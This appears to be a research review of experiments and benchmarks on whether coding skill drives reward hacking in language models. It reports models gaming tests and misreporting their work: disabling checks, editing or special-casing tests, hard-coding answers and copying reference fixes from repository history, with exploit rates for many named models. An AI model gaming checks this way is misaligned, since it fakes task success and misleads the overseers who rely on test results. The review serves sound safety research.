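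The model's programming did improve when it trained with the loophole closed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the experiment to ten runs of 400 updates each. For comparison, they also trained the model with the loophole open and a language model judge that took reward away from suspected exploits. With the judge, the model solved 12.7% of the test problems after training, slightly more than before. It solved far more when trained with the loophole closed.

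Legitimate training improved this model's programming and left its unprompted rate of this exploit near zero, though a small rise could have gone unnoticed. The earlier study collected ten answers to each of 113 test problems from each of three training runs, or 3,390 answers. At the original rate of 0.09%, about three of those would contain an exploit or an attempt. If training had doubled the rate, about six would, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance.

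The published results cover only exploits that the model wrote without being asked. The researchers had collected prompts that raised reward hacking in the untrained model for a different part of the study. They could have measured exploit ability by giving the same prompts to the model after legitimate training. The results might not have been very informative, because a test function that checks nothing is about the easiest exploit to write.

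The prompts also changed between training and testing. When the loophole was closed, the training prompts didn't mention a test function, but the test prompts did. The model therefore had no practice at solving problems when the prompt mentioned the function it could exploit.

Two other conditions in *Steering RL Training* provide that practice, because they left the loophole open but used a perfect detector to keep exploits from being rewarded. In one, a penalty cancelled the reward that an exploit earned by passing. The model then exploited the loophole about 0% of the time and learned to program better than it did with the loophole closed. However, this condition goes beyond legitimate training, because the penalty also teaches the model not to exploit.

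In the other condition, the researchers dropped every program flagged as an exploit from the update. To their surprise, the exploit rate rose to 0.9%. The detector flagged only programs that failed the real tests, so programs that solved the problem and also replaced the test function stayed in training and became more common. Rewarding only working solutions can therefore still reinforce exploit code that accompanies them.

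It's less clear why a perfect detector led to better programming than closing the loophole did. The researchers wondered whether the model still wasted effort on something like attempted exploits with the loophole closed, for example by defining test functions under names that nobody checked for. They didn't establish whether it did. If it did, an exploit rate of about 0% would understate how often the model tried such things.

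### EleutherAI's ordinary-data control

EleutherAI's follow-up experiment on djinn, the collection of problems with weak verifiers and planted hints, included a control model fine-tuned on generic coding and mathematics data. For every type of exploit, this model exploited the problems without being asked to no more than 10% of the time. A second control model, trained on examples of misaligned behaviour, also stayed under 10% and became more likely to refuse to answer.

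EleutherAI chose the 10% threshold arbitrarily, for a study of whether early signs can predict later exploiting. The exploit-trained model started at about 0.03%. A control that started at the same rate could have become a hundred times more likely to exploit, rising to about 3%, and still have counted as never having learned to. The result is good evidence that ordinary data didn't produce a habitual exploiter, but it provides little evidence about smaller changes.

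The comparison between the control and the exploit-trained model is also uneven, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The exploit-trained model learned from problems much like the test problems, while the control's training data differed from them in style, format and content. A closer control would have learned from the same problems and hints as the exploit-trained model, but with honest solutions. That would show whether training on honest solutions to problems with hints makes a model more or less likely to use the hints.

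The control also learned by imitation. On the problem-solving interpretation, searching for a program that passes is the skill that carries over to exploits, and a model doesn't search when it copies example answers. Even a perfectly matched control of this kind would test only whether exposure to good code makes a model a better exploiter. It would not show what happens when a model is trained for thousands of updates to find programs that a sound verifier accepts.

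### Countdown-Code with and without the cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* comes closer to isolating the effect of honest examples because one of its conditions removes only the cheating ones. The environment is a number game set up as a small software project. For example, an honest way to reach the target 23 from the numbers 3, 5 and 8 is 3 × 5 + 8. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and another with the code that checks the answer. It can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, replace it with an easier one or disable the check. Training rewards any submission that passes the check, and the researchers separately record whether it solves the original puzzle.

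Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning in this environment, without fine-tuning them beforehand. Two learned to exploit it. The other six got better at the game, even though an easier way to earn reward was available throughout.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on answers from o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated (in about 1.2% of cases) when it couldn't find a solution. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B soon cheated in most attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96% in the final test. Llama 3.1-8B stayed near zero despite the same examples, and some smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

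Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing every cheating answer (fewer than 200 of 15,599), then ran the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and by the end of training the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition. The model had practised on more than 15,000 honest solutions whether or not the cheating answers were removed, so a difference in skill can hardly explain why it cheated almost constantly when they were left in.

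In the clean condition, unlike the LeetCode baseline, the loophole stayed open during the reinforcement learning, and an exploit would have earned full reward. Honest practice did not lead the model to find it. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hadn't found the loophole without fine-tuning either, so this result doesn't show that the honest examples protected it. They may have helped indirectly, because an exploit gains less over honest attempts when those attempts succeed more often. In the two-strategy model, an exploit that always works has an advantage of $1-s$ over honest attempts with success rate $s$, which is only 0.22 when $s$ is 78%. An exploit could have been spreading too slowly for anyone to see.

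The cheating examples seem to have taught a particular trick. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, never altered the check and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. Both exploits are trivial to write, and a model's choice between them depended on its training history. This favours the learned-shortcut explanation over the clever-code view.

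### Whether training on code makes a model more susceptible

Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the behavior appeared in ordinary programming. They gave three of the models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers to satisfy them. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The exploit rate here is the share of programs passing the visible tests that were flagged.

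Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest rate, which rose from 4% before any training on the number game to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers infer that specialised pre-training on code makes a model more likely to exploit tests. If they are right, this is important to how reward hacking relates to programming skill, because pre-training on code gives models more programming practice than any other stage of training.

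The HumanEval results don't support the inference that specialised training on code makes a model more inclined to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and series, rose from 3% to 38%. With one answer to each of HumanEval's 164 problems, two identical models would differ by more than three percentage points over half the time by chance alone, and more often once failing programs are excluded. If code training had this effect, some sign of it should have appeared before the number game, when the two models were only one point apart.

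Other results from the same paper favour the inference more. Under direct reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the number game and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. But the only other model that learned to exploit it was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which isn't a code specialist. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on 2,000 answers, some of which were cheating ones. When 5% of the answers were cheating ones, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 40% and Qwen2.5-3B at about 19%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45–52%.

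A code specialist may need fewer examples before it starts using an exploit, but the evidence comes from only two pairs of models. Such a difference would concern how readily exploits spread once they are available and rewarded. It wouldn't show that skill was responsible, because a model that has read far more code has probably also read more test files, more workarounds and more discussion of both.

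In the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the check, whereas the exploits on HumanEval hard-coded answers to the visible tests. The researchers conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit rather than a specific method, which agrees with the experiments on held-out exploits. However, none of these HumanEval results come from training only on legitimate tasks, since the models had seen cheating and earned reward for it.

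### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

One experiment appears to contradict all of this. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini only on honest solutions and found that the model cheated more afterwards.

The tasks were easy coding problems, such as finding the smallest of three numbers. The prompt included test cases, one of them wrong, so a program had to special-case the wrong one to pass them all. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, and checked the set with a language model and by hand, which left 146 answers. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the instruction removed from the prompts.

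On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased the tests significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same answers made the model cheat less.

The answers included the model's reasoning, which was more suspect than the code. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one, the model considered working around a faulty test and then wrote the correct function. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction, so training on them without it teaches the model to think about beating the tests unprompted. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that this reasoning caused the increase in cheating.

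The researchers haven't completely isolated the cause. Commenters said the obvious check would be to train on the same code with the reasoning removed, and the researchers agreed. The effect also depended on how much a model cheated before training. The same answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. In every model, though, cheating was more common after training without the instruction than after training with it. Because one test in each problem was wrong, some of the special-casing may have been an attempt to do what the user seemed to want, judging by the tests.

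The experiment shows that training on legitimate tasks can make a model more likely to use exploits. Whatever the exact cause, it wasn't a gain in programming skill, since GPT-4o-mini could already find the smallest of three numbers, and training on 146 of its own answers can't have taught it much about code.

Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today, because it depends on removing an instruction that encouraged cheating. But reinforcement learning with a flawless verifier could teach related habits without any such instruction. One commenter suggested several, including thinking about how an answer will be evaluated, caring about a high score, and backing up to try something else when an approach fails. These habits help a model solve hard problems honestly, but they could also make it think of exploits more often, which is a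 more specific version of the persistence explanation. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it's the most plausible way for training on legitimate tasks to lead to cheating.

### A loose and a strict verifier on the same tasks

If training with a sound verifier were enough to teach reward hacking, a model trained that way should exploit a weaker verifier whenever it meets one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests for this, though on logic tasks rather than ordinary code.

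Each task describes some trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a rule in a simple logic language that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A loose verifier checks only that the rule gives the right direction for every train, so a plain list of the eastbound trains also passes, much as a lookup table passes a fixed set of tests. A strict verifier gives the trains and cars new names before checking the rule, so a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

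The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice with the same method for about 500 updates, using a different verifier as the source of reward each time. Throughout training, they scored the outputs of both runs with both verifiers.

With the loose verifier, the loose and strict scores rose together for about 250 updates. The loose score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the strict verifier, the difference stayed near zero throughout. The strictly trained model rarely gave the cruder answers that a weaker check would have accepted.

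This is the clearest evidence that legitimate training doesn't by itself produce exploits, because the two runs differed only in the verifier. But there was only one run of each kind, and the exploit was so easy that skill could hardly matter. The strictly trained model also had no incentive to output a list, because lists had received no reward during 500 updates on the same tasks. An ideal test would use an unfamiliar loophole and a problem the model can't solve, since it might behave differently there.

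For ordinary programming tasks, the nearest equivalent is Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, whose tests accidentally let some wrong solutions pass. Zhang chose the comparison in advance, and Rajan reports a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The difference may be small because many of the rewarded errors were ordinary bugs, which give a model no consistent trick to learn. However, this figure measures only success on the problems, and a model's tendency to exploit tests could change without affecting its success.

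### How legitimate ordinary training data are

In these experiments, researchers closed loopholes, filtered answers or used a specially built verifier. Developers train models on much larger collections of tasks, and Rajan's audit gives an idea of how much illegitimate work these contain. Rajan took 873 patches from the 5,016 recorded attempts used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B, ran each one alongside the real fix and compared their behavior.

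| Result of the comparison | Share of 873 patches |
|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the real fix on at least one input | 60.7% |
| Behaves differently on a case that the bug report describes | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to both model reviews | 6.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to at least one model review | 10.5% |

Rajan treats the 19.4% as an upper limit on wrong fixes, so it is not the share of exploits. In the first review, more than half of those patches differed harmlessly, for example in the order or format of their output. In 15 cases, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the real fix did. Differences on other inputs mean even less, since two good programmers will often handle an unmentioned case differently.

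Most of the wrong fixes that Rajan describes aren't exploits either. One loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to, and another dropped two security checks. These look like incomplete work that the tests failed to catch. But a few are plainly exploits. One special-cased the exact path that the test checked, and another recognised the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a table.

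The rate of wrong fixes varies between collections. In a sample from R2E-Gym, another public set of training attempts, a model review classified 5.4% of patches as wrong. In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3% of 384 patches, which Rajan considers a lower bound. For two tasks in the Nvidia set, the tests checked only unrelated changes from the same historical update, so a patch could earn full reward without addressing the bug report at all.

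It is misleading to compare these higher figures with the 1.2% of cheating answers that was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheat habitually. Every cheating answer in *Countdown-Code* tampered with the same small environment, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded the same tampering. The wrong fixes in real collections are mostly incomplete work, and they vary widely. The frequency of real exploits among them matters more, but Rajan gives examples rather than a count.

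Even a few exploits make it hard to treat a released model as the product of legitimate training. A newer model that is better at programming and also exploits more could have learned the exploits from its training tasks, even if its developers believed that all of those tasks were sound.

Removing every loophole in advance is difficult too. Maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 repository tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, and 23 still accepted a wrong patch. When a language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Using those tests unchecked would have replaced false accepts with false rejects, which also encourage exploits.

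### What nobody has tested yet

Each of the experiments supplies some parts of the ideal test.

| Experiment | Training | Gain in programming | Exploits without a request | Exploits on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, loophole closed | Reinforcement learning with sound tests | Clear | About 0% | Not reported |
| EleutherAI's control | Imitation of ordinary code and mathematics | Not reported | Below 10% for each type | Not reported |
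| Khalifa and colleagues, cheating answers removed | Imitation of honest answers, then reinforcement learning with the loophole open | Solved about 78% of number puzzles | Near zero | Not reported |
| Azarbal and colleagues | Imitation of honest answers with suspicious reasoning | None expected | Increased | Tested with the original instruction |
| Helff and colleagues, strict verifier | Reinforcement learning on logic rules | Not a programming task | Near zero | Not reported |

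The largest omission, in the last column, is that no published experiment seems to have made a model a better programmer through legitimate training and then asked it for exploits. Azarbal and colleagues tested their models with the instruction that encouraged special-casing, but the models could learn little about programming from their training. The claim that better programmers can write better exploits when asked is therefore still untested in the one design that could separate skill from other differences between models.

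The experiments also lack difficult exploits. A model could use most of the loopholes with a few lines of code or a list of names, and the harder ones in djinn appear only in a control trained by imitation. No experiment used legitimate reinforcement learning on large software projects with strict verifiers, where programming skill should matter most. The models were also small by current standards, at 4 and 7 billion parameters in the runs with sound verifiers.

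No one seems to have reopened a loophole after legitimate training to see how quickly the model learns to use it. In a related experiment, Wong and colleagues added easier problems to the LeetCode set, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%, and trained it with the loophole open. Only 60% of the runs ended in reward hacking, compared with all of them on the hard problems alone, and the hacking appeared about 70 updates later. Doubling the length of training on the easier set changed little. A model that has become good at hard problems through legitimate training might also be slow to adopt an exploit because it already succeeds often, but this experiment did not test that, since it changed the problems rather than the model's skill.

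Much of what researchers need for a better test already exists. They could train a model using only djinn's secure verifiers, confirm that it solves more problems than before, and then run the weak verifiers on the answers it gives with and without being asked for exploits.

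## Comparisons of released models

Most of the evidence so far on how programming skill relates to reward hacking comes from released models. Researchers can give many of these models the same tasks and see whether the ones that program better also reward hack more. But they can't control how developers trained each model, and two released models rarely differ only in programming skill.

### Before and after reasoning training

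Some developers release a model both before and after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of Olmo 3 32B. All four developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on training data that included mathematics and coding problems.

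Three of the study's eight settings count as coding. Two use programming problems, easy in one setting and hard in the other, and in each problem one test has the wrong expected output. The model has three turns, sees the expected outputs after each attempt, and can enter a command to give up. It games the task if its program passes every test, including the wrong one. In the third setting, the model works from a command line and finds that one of its task files is empty. It games this task if it makes up an answer without mentioning that the task is missing.

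The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its starting value. Averaged across models, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and by 301% in the coding ones. Olmo had the smallest rise, but its "before" model had learned to imitate the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so it may already have picked up some of the effect. The smallest rise among the other three pairs was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1.

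The researchers offer two explanations for the large rise in specification gaming on coding tasks. The models may have "demonstrated similar kinds of specification gaming during training", which is the learned-shortcut account. Or they may have "generalized from benign reasoning rollouts to specification game more often" (a rollout is one recorded attempt at a task). In that case, honest practice makes models exploit more, which must be true for the clever-code view to hold. The researchers say they can't tell how much each contributed, because they have no access to the developers' training environments.

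A third possibility is that the models became more able to exploit the tests. A program that special-cases the wrong test still has to pass all the sound ones. Suppose a model can pass the sound tests on 20% of the hard problems, and special-cases the wrong test in half of those cases, for an exploit rate of 10%. If reasoning training raises the 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, the exploit rate triples to 30%, although the model is no more willing to exploit than before. Ability can't be the complete explanation, because a model could also copy all the expected outputs from the feedback, which takes almost no skill. But before reasoning training, some models couldn't get far enough in the empty-file task to game it, so ability must explain part of the rise there too.

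Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long a model could reason, which improves performance on many tasks without changing the model's parameters. All six models they compared exploited more at the high reasoning level than at the low one. However, the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less exploitation. For the two Claude models, exploit rates with reasoning switched off were at least as high as at any other reasoning level. More reasoning seems to increase exploitation slightly, but the effect is inconsistent and small compared with the differences between models.

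### Two DeepSeek siblings

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has the most quoted comparison of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, with the same tasks and tools. The tasks are multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code, in an environment where the model can access some of the grader's files.

Thaman tested each model on only 40 task instances, ten from each of four families, plus 35 chains in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, so chance alone can't explain the difference. The intervals are probably too narrow, though, because each step counts as a separate observation and a model that cheats on one step may well cheat on the next. The rates for single task families are less reliable. The paper gives 0.4% for V3 on data tasks,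 but ten instances of six steps make only 60 observations, and even if all 35 chains came from that family, a single exploit would give a rate above 1%.

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero separately from the same base model, so R1-Zero is not a later version of V3. V3 was trained mainly through supervised fine-tuning, and R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone. The difference in their reward hacking could mean that reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to exploit, or that fine-tuning taught V3 not to. Thaman acknowledges that all the training after the base model differs and treats the result as strong evidence of an association.

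Programming skill is not a promising explanation for it. V3 completed 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero 81.2%, a small difference beside a 23-fold difference in exploiting. The same holds across the 13 models in the benchmark:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
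| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploiting is about 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With so few models, that is hard to distinguish from no correlation.

Thaman finds that how much reinforcement learning for reasoning dominates a model's training is a better predictor of exploitation. At each of the four developers, the model whose training emphasizes it more has the higher exploit rate. OpenAI's models range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, and Google's from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Anthropic pair is weaker evidence. Thaman classes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning-leaning model and Sonnet 4.5 as the one with broader training, but Sonnet 4.5 is also seven months newer, so Anthropic had time to address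 the problem.

Making tasks harder to solve honestly had a more uniform effect, raising the exploit rate of all 13 models. Thaman built hard variants with more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same available exploits. A typical honest success took 23 tool calls on these variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the individual increases for models that started near zero could be chance. This pattern is consistent with models exploiting partly because an honest solution looks long, and a more skilled programmer should find that solution shorter.

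### What changes along with skill

Both comparisons have the same weakness, which is that outsiders don't know whether the models' reinforcement learning used tasks with loopholes. A model may have learned to exploit loopholes from such tasks while it was becoming a better programmer.

According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to special-case tests at least partly to its reinforcement learning, which rewarded some instances of special-casing. Olmo 3's training data are public, so outsiders could in principle audit its tasks to determine whether the same thing happened there. For the other models, only the developers could do such an audit.

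Developers also rarely use reinforcement learning alone. The last stage of Olmo's training, for example, combined it with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. Before-and-after pairs keep the original model constant, which is an advantage over comparing unrelated models, but they measure the effect of everything the developer did in between.

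### Impossible tests

Comparing models of differing skill requires a way to tell exploits from honest successes. *ImpossibleBench* alters its tests so that no honest solution can pass them, which means any pass is an exploit.

Cheating on the benchmark varied most clearly with the kind of task. Under strict prompts that discouraged cheating, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of repository tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. On repository tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt and 66% with a looser one. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time with the strict prompt and 55% with the looser one.

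The more capable models generally cheated more on the repository tasks, and GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, cheated frequently. Within the Claude family, though, the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models showed less improvement. All the models in the study date from 2025.

The upward trend may partly reflect how often models succeed at cheating, as well as how often they try. *ImpossibleBench* uses a model's pass rate as its cheating rate, so failed attempts don't count. Strong models would therefore score higher even if weak models tried to cheat equally often. Gabor and colleagues make the same criticism, because in their benchmark Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes hard-coded a few of the answers and still failed the tests it could see.

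The skill needed to cheat depends on the method. On the tasks with contradictory tests, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was editing the tests, which almost any coding model could do. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including values that compare as equal to anything and functions that count how often the tests have called them, so that they can return two different outputs for the same input. This variety shows that GPT-5 and o3 could cheat in more ways or were more likely to try them, but not that they needed these methods, since editing a test worked as well.

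### Problems that models could solve honestly

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues tested whether models reward hack when an honest solution exists. They gave ten models the same tools and hard problems from programming contests. The latest models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers measured each model's coding ability by its success on the benchmark.

Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited both sound and ambiguous problems less often. Across all developers, the rate of exploiting showed no significant trend over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited sound problems much more often than the other models did, and Anthropic traced that model's special-casing to its training rewards.

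The researchers warn that the decline may be specific to a benchmark with fixed problems. As models solve more of the problems, they have less reason to exploit any, and they may now be exploiting harder tasks instead. This is a serious possibility, since models that never exploited Thaman's standard tasks did exploit the longer, harder variants.

The two benchmarks can also give different results for the same model. Gabor and colleagues point out that GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of their nine ambiguous problems but had a reward hacking rate of around 0% on the short problems of *ImpossibleBench* with similar tools. They suggest that a model may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but differs from its own than one that is plainly wrong.

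### One behaviour, three exploit rates

Some comparisons disagree only because they divide the number of exploits by different totals. Suppose two models each use an exploit in 10% of attempts, and every exploit passes. The weaker model solves another 10% of attempts honestly, and the stronger one solves 80%. Both have the same exploit rate per attempt, but exploits make up 50% of the weaker model's passes and about 11% of the stronger model's.

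| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 10% | 80% |
| Exploits | 10% | 10% |
| Failures | 80% | 10% |
| Exploits as a share of all attempts | 10% | 10% |
| Exploits as a share of passes | 50% | 11% |
| Exploits as a share of attempts without an honest solution | 11% | 50% |

If $e$ is the share of attempts that are exploits and $h$ the share that are honest solutions, the three rates in the lower half of the table are

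$$e,\qquad \frac{e}{e+h},\qquad \frac{e}{1-h}$$

The two models have the same rate of reward hacking across all attempts. The weaker model has a much higher rate among passing programs, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a passing program. The stronger model has a much higher rate among attempts that didn't end in an honest solution. This last rate is the closest measure of propensity if models exploit only when they are stuck, but nobody can be sure that they do.

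*EvilGenie* has a real case of this. In its test of companies' own coding agents, 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions on the sound problems passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. As a share of the submissions that passed the visible tests, the figure is 8.7%. For OpenAI's Codex agent, which solved many more problems, the corresponding figures are 1.4% and about 1.8%. So Claude's rate is three times Codex's by one measure and nearly five times by the other. (About a third of the Claude cases weren't exploits at all, just programs that were too slow or missed something.)

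Gabor and colleagues had the same problem comparing their results with Anthropic's. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time on coding tasks prone to reward hacking, but Gabor's team couldn't tell whether this was 5% of all tasks or only of those where the model passed the visible tests.

A study can also inflate a model's exploit rate by counting a task as exploited if the model exploits it in any of several attempts. With five independent attempts and a 10% chance of an exploit in each, the rate would be $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

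### A steep rise and a sudden fall

The largest changes in reward hacking between model generations appear in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), which audited 3,810 attempts, all of them passes, from several benchmarks for agents. Language models judged each attempt and confirmed a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific trick and that the trick bore on the grade. Two of the researchers also sorted 39 attempts by hand into honest work, exploits and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, and the automated judges gave those 31 the same labels.

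On the repository tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the rate of confirmed violations rose steeply and then fell sharply. Each rate is the share of tasks passed by a developer's models for which at least one passing attempt was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
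| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

If only the first two models from each developer are compared, better programmers appear to exploit more. But the usual exploit was to find the reference fix in the project's change history, which takes a command or two. GPT-5.1 could surely have done that, so a new ability to write the exploit can hardly explain the rise in OpenAI's rate from 2% to 68%. Later models may have been better at noticing that the history was there, or more inclined to use it.

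The fall is even harder to attribute to skill. Of the 13 tasks that Fable 5 passed and Fable 5.1 didn't, Fable 5 had exploited 12, probably because it couldn't do the work those tasks required. Of the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had exploited 24 and Fable 5.1 exploited four. So Fable 5 exploited at least 20 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed with no confirmed violation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the equivalent number is at least 63. Astra may well have solved tasks that Sol couldn't, but this is unlikely to explain all of them.

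Luo and colleagues rightly call their comparisons descriptive, since they did not standardise test conditions across models, including access to the change history and the network. If a later model had less access to the history, its hacking rate would fall even if its tendency to hack were unchanged. The rate also did not fall on every benchmark for Anthropic's models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1, though a change of that size may amount to a single task.

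### Gaps that shrink in stronger models

The opposite trend, with stronger models doing better, appears in *SpecBench*, where Zhao and colleagues measure how far a program's score on visible tests overstates its score on hidden ones:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, but add no requirements beyond the specification. For each task, a reference program passes both sets, so a gap of zero is always possible. The models include GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

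Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that is at best a rough guide to programming skill. Visible scores were close to the maximum for every model, so almost all the variation in the gaps came from the hidden tests. The trend is also inconsistent. When the researchers compared three ways of organising the search for a better program, Anthropic's Claude Code agent had gaps of roughly 43–48 points with each.

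The 90th-percentile gap across runs also grew with task size, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some short tasks are intricate and some long ones divide easily into parts.

Zhao and colleagues also sorted the programs by type of failure. Weaker models wrote fewer real solutions and more programs whose features worked separately but not together. Such failures account for far more of the gap than deliberate exploits do, so the downward trend mainly reflects differences in programming skill.

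A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set, so that models could see what they were getting wrong. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. If models had been gaming the narrower tests on purpose, adding broader tests should have narrowed the gap more consistently. In many cases, the models seem to have been unable to do what the tests asked.

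### Planted answers in ten kinds of work

The newest of these benchmarks, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), covers much more than programming. It gives agents hard assignments in ten categories, and most of them contain a clue that leads to something like an answer key. In one, a model has to design a protein so that a manager can assess the model's abilities, and a leftover log names the file with a colleague's submission. Opening that file counts as cheating, but coming across the log does not. The tasks look possible, which avoids the ambiguity of tests that contradict themselves.

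In the software category, a model must fix a reported problem in a project whose history contains the fix. Searching the history for that fix counts as cheating.

| Agent's model | Average over ten categories | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
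| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

A model's cheating in general is a poor guide to its cheating in code. GPT-6 Sol opened planted material in nearly every mathematics task but never looked for the reference fix in a software task. If exploiting were a by-product of programming skill, we would expect these models to cheat most in code. However, developers have known about cheating in code longer than in other areas, which may explain the difference.

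Phan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer models on 69 matched examples. The older models found fewer of the clues and were less likely to act on those they found. This is one of the few studies to measure the earlier formula's probabilities of noticing and choosing separately, and it suggests that being better at finding clues doesn't fully explain why the newer models cheat more.

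None of the matched examples were programming tasks, though. In the software category, both older models scored zero, as did GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, so the rise that Phan and colleagues found elsewhere doesn't appear in OpenAI's results for code. The average also doesn't show how much models differed on particular kinds of task. GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the tasks that asked where a photograph was taken, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated on none.

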